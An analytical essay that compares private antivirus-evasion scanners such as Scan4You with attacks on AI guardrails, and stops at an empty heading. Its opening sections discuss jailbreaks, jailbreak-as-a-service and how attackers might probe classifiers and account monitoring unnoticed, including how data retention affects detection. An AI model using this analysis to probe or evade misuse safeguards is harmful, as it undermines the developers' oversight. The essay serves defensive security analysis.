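# What the history of antivirus evasion markets predicts for attacks on AI guardrails

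## Malware detectors, AI guardrails and why a secret test is valuable

Antivirus software uses an engine to decide which files on a computer look malicious, then blocks them. Dozens of companies sell products built around such engines. From about 2009, criminals could pay to test new malware against many engines at once without the vendors finding out, and could keep changing the file until every engine let it through. AI developers now face a similar trade. They fit their models with guardrails, measures to stop an AI system from helping with harm, and other people sell ways around them. How far does the older trade predict the newer one?

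Attackers of both malware detectors and AI guardrails try a disguise, see whether the defence caught it, and try again. The main difference is that a criminal can install an antivirus engine on a private machine and test against it, while the guardrails of a commercial AI model run on servers that the developer controls.

### How an antivirus product reaches a verdict

The oldest detection method is the signature, a fingerprint of malware that the vendor has already seen. It may be a sequence of bytes from the file or a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Somebody has to find the malware before the vendor can create a signature, and a modified copy may no longer match. In *AV Testing SANS virus creation*, an open letter to a security training institute, Harley (2006) wrote that this leaves the vendor always "playing second" to the malware author.

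Products therefore check behaviour as well. The engine may search a file for odd features, run it briefly in an emulator, or monitor the running program for actions such as recording keystrokes or altering system files. One such sign is weak evidence, so the engine adds several together and blocks the file when the total passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more legitimate programs. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) also records behaviour on a computer and reports it to the vendor or the customer.

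A reputation check queries the vendor's server to find out whether a file, web address or domain has a bad record. CSF Tools' *SI-3* reproduces a security control in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology counts reputation among the methods that do not depend on signatures.

Microsoft's Defender Antivirus combines checks on the computer with checks in the cloud. According to Microsoft, the software on the computer first examines a file using local machine-learning models, behavioural analysis and detection of common malware. If those checks are inconclusive, it sends a description of the file to Microsoft's cloud service, which often responds within milliseconds. If the description is not enough, the service can request the file itself. By default, the computer sends file types that seldom contain personal data, including ordinary Windows programs, without asking the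 user. Microsoft's servers can then run the file in isolation and analyse it. This process helps protect the customer, but it also reveals the file's existence to Microsoft, which a malware author who is still testing would want to avoid.

### The layers of an AI guardrail

AI developers have also come to use layered defenses. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes the major laboratories as converging on safeguards spread across the model, the application around it and the monitoring of its use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains its own approach in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

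Guardrails begin in training, where the model learns to decline requests for help with harmful illegal activity and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code or fraudulent content. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. Most jailbreaks are narrow, but a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so it is far more valuable to anyone who plans to use it repeatedly or sell it.

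Classifiers are separate models that read a user's input or the AI's output and decide whether to block it. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and runs several at once, each looking for one type of violation. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or withhold the answer entirely. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic instead sent requests flagged in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a less capable model and notified the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests were harmless. Like antivirus vendors, Anthropic had to set a threshold that balances missed threats against false positives. It expected many false positives among biologists and accepted them because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

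Anthropic also monitors accounts, since a single request can look innocent when fifty together do not. It condenses individual interactions into summaries and searches these for patterns. Its staff also compare spikes in activity with normal use and read the forums where hackers gather. They can warn a user or close the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic had earlier reported for the previous six months. Users appealed 398,000 of the 2026 bans and won 42,000 of those appeals. The totals cover every kind of policy violation, so they don't show how many jailbreakers were banned, but they suggest that bans are routine and that anyone trading in access has to plan for them.

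AI guardrails correspond only loosely to antivirus software. A classifier does much the same job as an antivirus engine, and account monitoring resembles a reputation check on the customer instead of the file. Trained refusals have no good counterpart, because the model that refuses is also the tool the attacker wants to use, whereas an antivirus engine is only an obstacle between malware and its target.

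### What a secret test is worth

No antivirus engine catches everything, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. An attacker who tries enough times can expect to find a gap, so the defender's best hope is often to notice the attempts.

In a private test, an attacker tries an attack against a defence without the defender learning about it. Free multi-engine scanners, websites such as VirusTotal that check a file against many antivirus engines at once, do not normally offer this. *The darker side of online virus scanners*, a post on Securelist, the research blog of the antivirus company Kaspersky, explains that if 10 engines detected a suspicious file and 22 did not, the service by default sent the file to the 22 vendors that had missed it. A virus writer who tested there was therefore giving the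 file to the companies it had fooled. The post also describes a website that ran files through 15 antivirus programs for a dollar each and guaranteed that none would reach an antivirus company. A scanner sold to criminals on that promise is called a counter-antivirus service, or CAV. Scan4You, which dates from 2009, was one.

If each test independently has probability p of alerting the defender, one test goes unnoticed with probability 1 − p, and n tests all go unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

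| Chance that one test alerts the defender | All of 10 tests unnoticed | All of 100 tests unnoticed | All of 500 tests unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (private test) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |

The values of p are illustrations, not measurements of any product. A risk that looks negligible for one test matters a lot to an attacker who has to run hundreds. At 1% per test, the attacker has a better than even chance of raising an alarm by the 70th test. Private tests don't add to that risk, however many the attacker runs, and at a dollar a file, 500 of them cost 500 dollars.

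Independence between tests is a strong assumption, and it can make the estimated share of attackers who go unnoticed too low or too high. Suppose half of all attackers use a disguise that the defender's monitoring cannot see, while the other half run a 2% risk of detection with each test. The average risk is still 1%, but about half of the attackers will finish 500 tests unnoticed, compared with 0.7% if every attacker ran an independent 1% risk per test. Monitoring that accumulates evidence has the opposite effect, because the 400th suspicious request from an account is more likely to raise an alarm than the first. The tests can also change the defence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker with a flagged account would then be testing a stricter defence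 than other customers face, and might not know it.

The formula also leaves out what the attacker loses when an alarm goes off. A malware author can lose the whole disguise, since a vendor that has the file can write a signature for it. Someone probing an AI model may lose only an account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats detection this way when it describes how a hypothetical developer could measure its guardrails. Hired testers try to get harmful requests answered. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer leaves the account open and adds time to the tester's score. A separate team estimates how long it would take to obtain a new account. If each test has a 1% chance of a ban, 500 tests lead to five bans on average. If replacing each account takes a day, the attacker loses a working week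 and can then continue. I find this more realistic for AI, with one large exception. If the developer also learns how the jailbreak works and patches it, the attacker loses the jailbreak, just as the malware author loses the disguise.

### Four questions that separate the cases

A counter-antivirus service runs its own copies of the antivirus engines, so it controls what leaves the machine. But according to Microsoft's documentation, a product cut off from the vendor's cloud falls back on local analysis, so testing in isolation reveals little about the layers that depend on the vendor's servers. With a commercial AI model, the developer runs the classifiers and the account monitoring, and an outsider has no copy to practise on. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's involvement. Their users can test in complete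 privacy, but they are testing only the model's trained refusals.

A defender can receive evidence of an attacker's test without learning from it. In *Needles in a Haystack*, Graziano, Canali and colleagues studied a public sandbox, a service that runs suspicious programs in a controlled environment and reports what they do. Malware authors had been testing their work there, and samples from famous espionage campaigns had arrived months or even years before anyone detected them in the wild. Graziano later softened the point, saying that security companies usually detected such threats within hours but took much longer to connect the samples to the right campaign.

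Searching a public scanning platform's records can uncover many cases of malware under development. Huang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms*, searched 153 million VirusTotal submissions from 102 days in 2015 and 2016 for signs of malware development, such as one submitter sending similar files that fewer and fewer engines flagged. They identified 1,623 cases with 13,855 samples. On first submission, 64% of the samples evaded every engine. The researchers closely examined a tenth of these undetected samples, and every one they examined was malicious.

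How secretly an attacker can test an AI guardrail depends partly on what data the developer keeps. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer stores neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately, while repeated probing and coordination between accounts may show only across many interactions. Such a test is not private, since the automated checks still run, but the developer cannot build up the record that makes an attacker's 400th attempt riskier than the first. OpenAI proposes an automated system that looks across related interactions and sends the company a limited warning without the underlying text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*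 (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's policy of requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or higher capability. Anthropic later relaxed this policy. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* allowed eligible customers zero retention until Anthropic's own system, which keeps the data in the customer's cloud, was ready. Legitimate customers' demand for privacy therefore affects how much a developer can learn about attackers.

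Intermediaries also make it harder for developers to tell who is using their models. In jailbreak-as-a-service, a seller sells access to a commercial model along with a jailbreak, so the developer may see only the seller's account. In LLMjacking, criminals use stolen credentials to run AI models at someone else's expense, so the suspicious traffic appears under the victim's name.

Malware sellers use crypters, tools or services that disguise a file so that antivirus engines do not recognise it, but these disguises stop working well once vendors obtain a sample. As early as 2006, Harley wrote that most vendors updated their products at least daily and usually had detection available within hours of a report. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. In both cases, the defender can respond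 only after discovering the attack. *Rapid Response* (2024), which tested ways of blocking new jailbreaks from a few examples, likewise says the approach can limit misuse if developers identify a jailbreak before malicious users exploit it. Testing in private lets an attacker finish developing an attack before the defender can discover it and begin to respond.

A malware author usually cannot choose a weaker defence, because the victim has already chosen the antivirus product. Someone who wants to infect thousands of strangers has to get past most of the popular engines, which is why a scanner with dozens of them is worth paying for. Someone who wants an AI model's help needs only one model that is capable enough. Defences differ between developers and between successive models from the same developer. In the comparison that Anthropic published with Fable 5, one earlier Claude model had no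 safeguards that block cyber requests. A less defended model may also be less capable, which hardly matters for writing a simple fraudulent email. But an attacker who needs the strongest models has a reason to keep testing the harder defence.

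## VirusTotal and the first private scanners

VirusTotal opened to the public in June 2004 with 11 antivirus engines and one computer. It processed about 5,000 files that month and well over 3 million in October 2009. By July 2011 it was running 43 engines. *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* (Harley and Canto, 2011) gives these figures. Harley worked with the antivirus company ESET, and Canto was an engineer at Hispasec, the firm that created VirusTotal.

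The service depended on an exchange in which the public got free scans and antivirus companies got new malware (VirusTotal, *Maintaining a healthy community*, 2016). Much of what the companies received was harmless, and filtering it out took time. The research institute IMDEA Software (2023), which studied VirusTotal's reports with the Norton Research Group, put the malicious share at 41% to 47%, depending on how many antivirus engines had to agree that a sample was malicious.

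At first, VirusTotal let users tick a box to keep a file from the antivirus vendors. The company removed that option in early 2008, and its *Historic Terms of Service* includes a version under which partners receive every sample immediately. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service now uses more than 70 scanners, and paying customers can search the stored files and obtain their contents.

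VirusTotal's searchable archive is a risk to a malware author even when no engine flags the uploaded file. Vendors have no obvious reason to examine the file on the day it arrives, but VirusTotal keeps a copy that a researcher can find months later. IMDEA Software counted 600,000 files, 0.3% of the samples, that no engine flagged at first and at least four flagged later. The count doesn't show who uploaded the files or whether sharing led to their detection, but it does show that a clean result on VirusTotal could be temporary.

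### Demand for a scanner that shared nothing

Distrust of VirusTotal, as well as compulsory sharing, helped create this market. According to the Securelist post about avcheck.ru, the dollar-a-file scanner, VirusTotal's opt-out was still available, so malware authors could test a file for free and ask VirusTotal not to pass it on. But some people believed a rumour that VirusTotal sent every file to the vendors whatever the user chose, and avcheck.ru catered to them.

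Demand for private testing tools seems to have grown after the opt-out disappeared. In MyBroadband's *Cyber-crooks developing testing tools* (2008), the antivirus company Panda Security reported a surge of interest in them at the time of the change. Panda gave no numbers, so timing is the only evidence linking the two. The company had also seen malware authors boast on forums about VirusTotal results in which no vendor detected their work. Because they used these results as advertising, they would still need a way to produce them after the change.

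The three tools Panda found ran on the criminal's own computer and were awkward to use. Two required the user to install every antivirus product, and the third was simpler but covered few engines. A website could install the products once and charge many customers to use them.

Krebs on Security (2009), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, described two such counter-antivirus services. One of them, Av-check.com, charged $1 per file or $40 a month to check files against 22 products, including those of Kaspersky, McAfee, Symantec and Trend Micro. The subscription saved money only for customers who checked more than 40 files a month, so the operators presumably expected some customers to test more than one file a day. The operators promised to run the checks only on their own machines, delete each file immediately afterwards and pass nothing to anyone else.

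Virtest.com used a slightly different set of products. Its operators said they had stopped those products from exchanging any information about files with the vendors. They also promised that customers' files "will never appear in the fresh AV signature bases". They could not guarantee this, because a vendor could still get the malware from one of its own infected customers. Virtest also checked exploit packs, kits that criminals plant on a malicious or hacked website to install software through known security holes in a visitor's browser. Many antivirus products had begun to scan web pages, so the kits' makers needed to test their work too. Both services accepted only virtual currencies.

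Krebs on Security pointed out that nothing stopped a hacker from buying a licence for each antivirus product and selling scans to others. Securelist noted that this clearly violated the licence agreements and that the vendors could sue.

Malware authors who left VirusTotal for a private scanner had little means of checking the operator's promise to keep their unreleased files secret. In The CyberWire's *No Distribute Scanners help sell malware*, Daniel Hatheway, an analyst at the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, said that even criminals had trouble trusting these scanners because they had only the operators' word that nobody else received the files.

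### Alerts after release

A file that every antivirus product misses today may be detected next week. Krebs on Security (2010) found two services that addressed this by rescanning files. Scan4You charged 15 cents to check a file against 30 products, far less than av-check.com had charged a few months earlier. Customers could have the file rescanned every one to 24 hours and get an email or chat message when a product began to detect it. Avcheck.ru offered a similar service with fewer products and fewer kinds of alert.

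These alerts kept the scanner useful after the malware was in circulation. With hourly rescans, an author could learabout a new signature within about an hour and send out a replacement, whereas otherwise they might not find out until infections started to fail. If each rescan cost the usual 15 cents, a day of hourly rescans would cost $3.60. The vendor's signature would still catch old copies, but it would protect fewer of the people the author had yet to attack.

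Harley and Canto describe a criminal network that worked on this principle. It paid partners to install the TDSS trojan, gave them statistics on which antivirus products detected it, and routinely supplied a newly disguised copy once most of those products did.

A clean scan tested only part of a victim's defences, though. Harley and Canto explain that VirusTotal ran command-line versions of the engines. Some of these emulated a file briefly, but none observed what it did when it actually ran or how it had reached the computer. A product could therefore miss a file on VirusTotal and still block it on a user's computer. A clean result from a private scanner built the same way would have been just as misleading.

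### Recorded Future's 75%

*Uncover Unseen Malware Samples With No Distribute Scanners* (Hatheway and Granger, 2018), a study for Recorded Future, is the best-known measurement of what private scanners hid. No-distribute scanners check files with multiple antivirus engines and keep the files private. Malware sellers often scan their product on one and post a link to the result to show buyers that few or no engines detect it. Recorded Future collected these links from criminal forums and similar sites and recorded the details on each results page, including the file's name, size, scan date and hash, but did not obtain the files themselves.

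The data ran from 1 January to 18 May 2018. Hatheway and Granger looked for each unique hash on the traditional multi-engine scanners and found 25% of them on at least one. They had never seen the other 75% there. Of the hashes that appeared on both kinds of scanner, 45% had turned up first on a no-distribute scanner. As shares of the whole collection, the results look like this:

| Where the hash appeared | Share of all hashes |
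| --- | --- |
| No-distribute scanners only | 75% |
| Both, no-distribute scanner first | about 11% |
| Both, traditional scanner first | about 14% |

The share of privately tested malware that researchers had never seen may be lower than three quarters, mainly because the files were compared by hash, and a hash changes whenever the file changes at all. Hatheway and Granger warn that some of the hashes came from malware builders, programs that produce a new file each time a criminal changes the server the malware reports to. Researchers might already have a hundred near-identical copies of a piece of malware, and the 101st would still count as unseen.

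Antivirus vendors may also have files that are absent from the public scanners, because they collect files from their own customers' computers. Palo Alto Networks (2016), a security company, described VirusTotal as one of its many sources of samples. Recorded Future also could not examine the 75% to confirm that they were malicious. Links from criminal forums are a good reason for suspicion, but Hatheway told The CyberWire that people with ordinary privacy concerns used these scanners too.

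Some of the files may have been missing because they were new. The study came out on 14 June, less than four weeks after the collection period ended. In its main example, a cryptocurrency miner, the seller's first advertisement linked to private scan results on 18 December 2017, but a related file didn't reach a traditional scanner until 11 April. Files from May had much less time to reach one before the study came out.

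The selection bias is harder to correct for. Recorded Future saw only results that somebody had chosen to post, which were probably favorable scans of finished products. Earlier failed versions, and malware whose authors didn't want to sell it, would mostly be missing. Hatheway and Granger published percentages without the number of hashes behind them, and their employer was offering its customers alerts built on this data. They did establish that many files advertised to criminals had no exact match on the public scanners. This is consistent with sellers avoiding those scanners, but it doesn't show what share of all malware authors did so.

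### Authors who tested in public anyway

Many malware authors did not bother with secrecy. Graziano and colleagues found them in the records of Anubis, a free public sandbox that received 32 million submissions between 2006 and 2013. Security companies and researchers sent most of the files in bulk. The team removed these bulk submissions, files that Symantec or VirusTotal had already seen, and files that were packed (compressed in a way that hides a program's code), which left about 122,000 files.

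The researchers then looked for groups of very similar files that arrived within days of each other, as successive drafts of one program would. They found 5,972 groups and labelled 157 by hand to train a classifier to distinguish malware development from other activity. In testing, it recognised 97.4% of the development cases and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others. The classifier marked 3,038 groups as probable malware development, and antivirus engines later identified malware in 1,474 of them. Many of the rest held small programs written only to gather information about the sandbox.

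Some malware authors left themselves exposed. One submitted three versions of a trojan in about 15 minutes, adding a check for the sandbox in the second and adjusting it in the third. Another tested a trojan that connected back to the computer it had been uploaded from, which could have helped investigators locate that machine. Graziano and colleagues saw similar connections in 1,817 other groups.

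This carelessness often went unpunished. Symantec later detected 228 of the files on its customers' computers, on average 135 days after their authors or someone else had submitted them to Anubis. Some had infected more than 1,000 machines. By 2016 VirusTotal was receiving about 1.2 million files a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*, and a malware author might reasonably have expected to go unnoticed among so many.

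Anubis was a sandbox, so its users may have wanted to study the analysis environment more than to test their malware against antivirus engines. But the cases Huang and colleagues found come from VirusTotal, at a time when private scanners had been on sale for years at a dollar a file or less. Neither study shows what proportion of malware authors tested in public, since those who paid for secrecy would not appear in the data. Graziano and colleagues probably also missed some of the more professional authors by leaving out packed files. Their study and Recorded Future's each observed a different part of the same population. Together they suggest that private testing was useful to malware authors, but that many managed without it because defenders were slow to use the data they had.

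### The 2016 rule on vendors

VirusTotal also had trouble with security companies that paid for access to its files and to the verdicts of other vendors' engines without contributing an engine of their own. Luis Corrons of PandaLabs, Panda Security's research arm, complained to SecurityWeek that newcomers relied on other vendors' work while telling customers that antivirus was dead.

On 4 May 2016 VirusTotal, by then a Google subsidiary, changed its terms to require scanning companies that wanted antivirus results through its paid services to put their own scanners on its public site. New scanners also needed a certification or independent review that followed an industry body's testing standards. Symantec and Trend Micro welcomed the change. SecurityWeek reported that the newer companies were appalled at the accusations against their methods.

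Companies that relied on other vendors' verdicts could also spread errors, which was a reason beyond fairness to discourage the practice. Harley and Canto had described how other companies could adopt one company's false alarm without checking it. Each copied verdict added a detection but no new evidence, so several companies could appear to have independently flagged a harmless file.

The rule covered verdicts but not the supply of malware samples. Five days later, Palo Alto Networks told customers that it would keep its access to all file samples and that it didn't depend on anyone else's verdicts. A company could therefore still study the pooled malware without contributing an engine. AI developers would also have to decide who must contribute what if they pooled jailbreaks. The rule also didn't restrict who could upload a file. Newcomers that complied made their engines available on the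 public site, where malware authors could test against them too, although these versions lacked the features that worked only in the full product.

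## Scan4You, 2009 to 2018

Scan4You began as one of several cheap scanners and became the largest known counter-antivirus service. It is also the best documented, because an antivirus company monitored part of its traffic for five years and its two operators were prosecuted in an American court.

Scan4You was run by two childhood friends, Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs. Bondars, a programmer in Riga, built the service and maintained its servers, while Martisevs advertised it and dealt with customers. *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, a study by Trend Micro, which had monitored the service's traffic, reports that a Scan4You web domain was registered in September 2009. The service eventually checked files against more than 35 antivirus engines, and customers could pay by PayPal, WebMoney or Bitcoin.

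Bondars and Martisevs had a reputation among criminals, which helped customers trust them with unreleased files. Trend Micro connected both men to Eva Pharmacy, a spam gang that sold prescription drugs, and Bondars to web domains that controlled the banking trojans SpyEye and ZeuS. Martisevs testified that they also used Scan4You to develop their own malware, according to the Fourth Circuit's appeal decision, *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (2020). An operator who tests his own malware on a scanner has a reason not to let it share files with antivirus companies, and customers may have found that more reassuring than a promise on a website.

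### Citadel, the resellers and the Target breach

Scan4You had an application programming interface (API) that let other programs submit files and collect the results. Other criminals could therefore build the scanner into their own products.

The developer of Citadel, a kit for producing and running banking malware, built Scan4You into the kit through its API. Each buyer generated copies of the malware with a program called a builder and could scan them from inside the kit. Malwarebytes' *Citadel*, a security company's description of the kit, mentions testing those copies on scanners like Scan4You. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* reports that Citadel infected more than 11 million computers and caused over $500 million in fraud losses. Those totals are for Citadel as a whole, and nobody has estimated how much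 smaller they would have been if the developer had used a different scanner, or none.

The API also let others resell Scan4You's scans. The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S* describes a franchise, managed by Martisevs, in which entrepreneurs outside Russia paid to open local scanning sites that ran on Scan4You's infrastructure. Trend Micro names seven resellers, including RazorScanner for German speakers, a site for Spanish speakers, and reFUD.me, whose British owner later received a prison sentence. A reseller could offer dozens of engines without maintaining any of them. Because these sites relied on Scan4You, the number of scanners advertised on criminal forums exceeded the number of independent ones.

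The Justice Department said Scan4You had "at least thousands" of users. Symantec, an antivirus company that testified for the prosecution, put the number at 30,000 or more in *Scan4You Masterminds Found Guilty by U.S. Court*. In his plea agreement, Martisevs accepted that the service had scanned millions of malicious files.

One of those customers took part in the November 2013 hack of the American retailer Target, in which thieves stole about 40 million card numbers and some 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. The Justice Department does not name the retailer but puts its expenses at about $292 million. According to The Daily Beast's report on Martisevs's plea documents, the hackers submitted variations of their card-stealing code to Scan4You four times in two weeks, which would have cost 60 cents at the single-scan price, and then deployed it on the weekend of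 Black Friday.

It is much less clear that those 60 cents made a difference. Los Angeles Times' *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison* (2018) reports that a Verizon expert who had helped investigate the breach said the files tested on Scan4You were probably for finding where Target stored payment information. That doesn't fit well with the plea documents' description of card-stealing code. According to court testimony, the hackers did not use Scan4You to get into Target's systems or to take the data. Bondars's lawyers added that the hackers had also run the malware through a mainstream scanner, and that Target's own security system had detected the intrusion but Target had not acted on the warning. If so, the private test helped the thieves get past the antivirus engines but not everything else Target had installed, and Target's failure to act on the alarm probably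 mattered more.

### Fifteen cents a scan

Scan4You charged $0.15 for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000 scans, which is $0.0003 each. The subscription was cheaper for anyone running more than 200 scans a month. A person adjusting one piece of malware by hand would seldom need that many, but a reseller or a kit with a built-in scanner easily could.

Trend Micro estimated from the scans it observed and the advertised prices that Scan4You took in around $15,000 a month in 2013. That income could have come from 500 subscriptions or 100,000 single scans, and the mix is unknown. If 500 subscribers had used their full allowance, Scan4You would have run 50 million scans a month, which is hard to reconcile with a plea agreement that puts the number of files scanned over the service's whole life in the "millions". So either most subscribers used a small fraction of their allowance, or much of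 the money came from single scans. At 100,000 single scans a month, the total over nearly eight years would be about 9 million, which fits the plea agreement better. The comparison is rough, since the scans also included web addresses and repeat checks of the same file.

Earning this income took a lot of tedious work. Trend Micro describes the difficulty of managing around 100 virtual machines (simulated computers that run as software on a physical one) with different antivirus products installed. Somebody had to keep every product up to date and make sure that it did not report back to its vendor. An income of $15,000 a month comes to $150 per machine, before subtracting the cost of servers and any licences the operators paid for, and without accounting for the two men's time. Bondars received half the proceeds, so his share would have been about $7,500 a month at most. Trend Micro considered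 this poor pay compared with click fraud or theft from online bank accounts, and the Los Angeles Times also reports that Bondars made little money from the service.

Trend Micro suggests that some scanners began as a gang's internal tool, which the gang opened first to business associates and later to anyone who would pay. An operator who needs a scanner anyway has already paid most of the cost, and outside customers help to cover it. This could explain why the two men ran Scan4You, since they were testing malware of their own, but nothing in the court record establishes that the service started this way.

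The costs also help explain who bought scans. A small criminal saved a great deal by sharing a scanner, but a rich gang could afford to build its own and avoid trusting an outside operator. Rove Digital, an Estonian group that made its money from click fraud, had a private scanner by 2009. The gang behind the Mevade malware planned one as well, but Trend Micro does not know whether it was finished. Public services like Scan4You were therefore probably most useful to people in the middle, who had enough at stake to want secrecy but not enough money or patience to maintain their own scanner.

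### The web addresses that reached Trend Micro

Malware usually depends on websites as well as files. A victim may get it from a malicious page, and once installed it may receive commands from a server. An attacker preparing a campaign therefore also wants to know whether the new addresses of these pages and servers would pass a reputation check. In April 2012, Scan4You announced that it could check addresses against Trend Micro's product.

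Each of these address checks went to Trend Micro's servers. Scan4You's operators had switched off the reports that antivirus products send about files, though some information about scanned files still got through during limited periods. They could not switch off the address checks without losing the results customers had paid for.

Trend Micro's researchers noticed Scan4You that summer while following a group that rented out an exploit kit called g01pack. Only minutes before the kit's latest attacks began, Trend Micro received queries from a few internet addresses in Latvia checking whether it already blocked the web pages that hosted the attacks. The same machines sent queries about many other malicious addresses, some of which the researchers had never seen. The machines also repeatedly checked a test address under Scan4You's own name, where no website existed. The operators used these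 checks to make sure their scripts still worked, but the checks also let Trend Micro identify the traffic as Scan4You's. The company recorded the test requests until May 2017.

According to Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, the company could in many cases block a new domain before attackers used it. Scan4You customers were checking whether an address was still unknown to vendors, but the check itself gave Trend Micro a reason to suspect it. Trend Micro doesn't report how many domains it blocked or how many attacks failed as a result, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The blocks would have protected only Trend Micro's own customers, and an attacker who noticed one could register another address. But the blocks apparently never alarmed Scan4You's operators enough to make them stop the checks.

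Scan4You continued to promise anonymity and, as far as Trend Micro could tell, never warned its customers about the address checks. Its rival VirusCheckMate ran similar checks but told users that the vendors would see the addresses. Its use still grew considerably in 2015. Some customers evidently thought the results were worth the exposure, or used the service only to scan files.

### How a toolmaker became an accomplice

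The leak showed Trend Micro what Scan4You's customers were testing. Identifying who ran the service was a separate problem, which Bondars made easier. He hosted the scanner on the corporate servers of a Latvian internet provider that also hosted the software company he worked for, and he let relatives put personal websites on some of the same infrastructure. The email account he used to register domains for banking malware had his real name and photograph.

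Trend Micro was in close contact with the FBI from the spring of 2014, and the two sides at trial disputed how much its information had contributed to the case. The lead FBI agent testified that he had connected Bondars to Scan4You through court orders and the contents of email accounts. The defence said he had actually relied on Trend Micro, which it accused of improperly entering Scan4You's administrative page. Under questioning, the agent conceded that he "may have" used the company's information. The Fourth Circuit noted the trial court's finding that nobody had alleged, or could have alleged, that the government broke the law by relying on that information. It did not settle whether Trend Micro had entered the page.

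In 2013 Martisevs told Bondars that American authorities were investigating the service. Later he sent Bondars news of a partner's arrest in Britain and an article that called Scan4You perhaps the best-known service of its kind. They discussed scaling back but carried on as usual. American prosecutors could not reach Martisevs, a Russian citizen living in Russia, until April 2017, when police took him off a train at the Latvian border. Russia protested his arrest as a kidnapping, but Latvia extradited both men to the United States. The Justice Department says Scan4You operated until 2016, but Trend Micro kept receiving requests from it until 9 May 2017, when the number of new domains fell to zero.

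Martisevs pleaded guilty in March 2018. Bondars went to trial in Virginia that May and argued that a scanner has lawful uses and that he was not responsible for how strangers used his. The argument had some basis, since people with ordinary privacy concerns do use private scanners. But the jury convicted him of two conspiracies, one to commit computer intrusions and one to commit wire fraud, and of aiding and abetting intrusions. It acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud.

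On appeal, the Fourth Circuit explained why selling a tool could amount to aiding a crime. The law requires an act that furthers the offence and an intention to help it happen. Bondars met the first requirement by building and selling the scanner. On intention, the judges compared him to a man in an earlier case who had sold blank plastic cards to counterfeiters. The cards were legal, but the man kept supplying them knowing what his buyers did with them. Bondars's conduct suggested similar knowledge. He had advertised on hacking forums, promoted other people's malware on Scan4You's website, hidden behind aliases and talked with Martisevs about the risk of prosecution. He could be guilty without having spoken to his customers or knowing who they were.

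The conviction therefore depended as much on what the operators knew and how they marketed the service as on the scanner itself. A seller who kept less incriminating records and advertised to ordinary privacy-minded users would be harder to convict. The court's opinion is also unpublished, so it does not bind later courts in the same circuit.

### The $20.5 billion loss

In September 2018 Judge Liam O'Grady sentenced Bondars to 14 years in prison. The maximum was 35 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*. The judge also found a loss of $20.5 billion, although the business took in perhaps $15,000 a month.

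The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2015) defines "loss" as the greater of the harm that resulted and the harm that the offender intended. The judge need only make a reasonable estimate of the loss, which raises the offence level, a score that guides the length of the sentence. For stolen payment cards, a First Circuit opinion quotes a further rule that the loss "shall be not less than $500 per access device". An access device can be a card number, and the minimum applies even if nobody spends money with it.

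The arithmetic is then short:

| Component | Calculation | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen card numbers | 40 million × $500 | $20.0 billion |
| Citadel fraud | the Justice Department's figure | $0.5 billion |
| Total | | $20.5 billion |

The Justice Department's announcement doesn't show how the judge reached the total, so this derivation is an inference, but a match this close is unlikely to be chance. If the derivation is right, nearly 98% of the figure comes from multiplying a count of cards by a fixed sum. Target's expenses of $292 million come to about $7 for each stolen card. That leaves out what banks and cardholders lost, but those losses would have to be enormous to bring the average near $500.

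Courts have disagreed about the rule. In an appeal that FindLaw reproduces, the Fourth Circuit, whose territory includes Virginia, upheld a loss of at least $1 million for about 2,000 access devices. The Sixth Circuit strongly criticized the rule in *United States v Riccardi* in 2021. A lower court had counted $500 for each stolen gift card regardless of its actual value, for a total of $752,500, which implies 1,505 cards. The judges observed that no dictionary defines loss that way. They also objected that the minimum appears only in the commentary to the guidelines, which may interpret the guidelines but not add to them.

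The rule may not have changed Bondars's offence level. The top bracket in the 2015 manual adds 30 levels for any loss above $550 million. Citadel's $500 million and Target's $292 million total $792 million, so if the judge accepted both sums, he would have reached the top bracket without assigning any value to the cards.

The $20.5 billion is a poor measure of the damage that Scan4You caused. It includes no estimate of what would have happened without the scanner, and it includes all the losses from two crimes in which other people wrote the malware, broke into the computers and took the money. Still, Scan4You's operators earned little from crimes on this scale. Even if the service had taken in $45,000 a month throughout its existence, three times the estimate for 2013, the total would have been about $4 million, or roughly one five-thousandth of the $20.5 billion.

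Martisevs received a shorter sentence in April 2019. His lawyer told the Russian news agency TASS that the court had given him 78 months and ordered him to pay about $8.8 million in restitution. The Daily Beast had expected no more than 30 months under his plea agreement.

### Where the customers went

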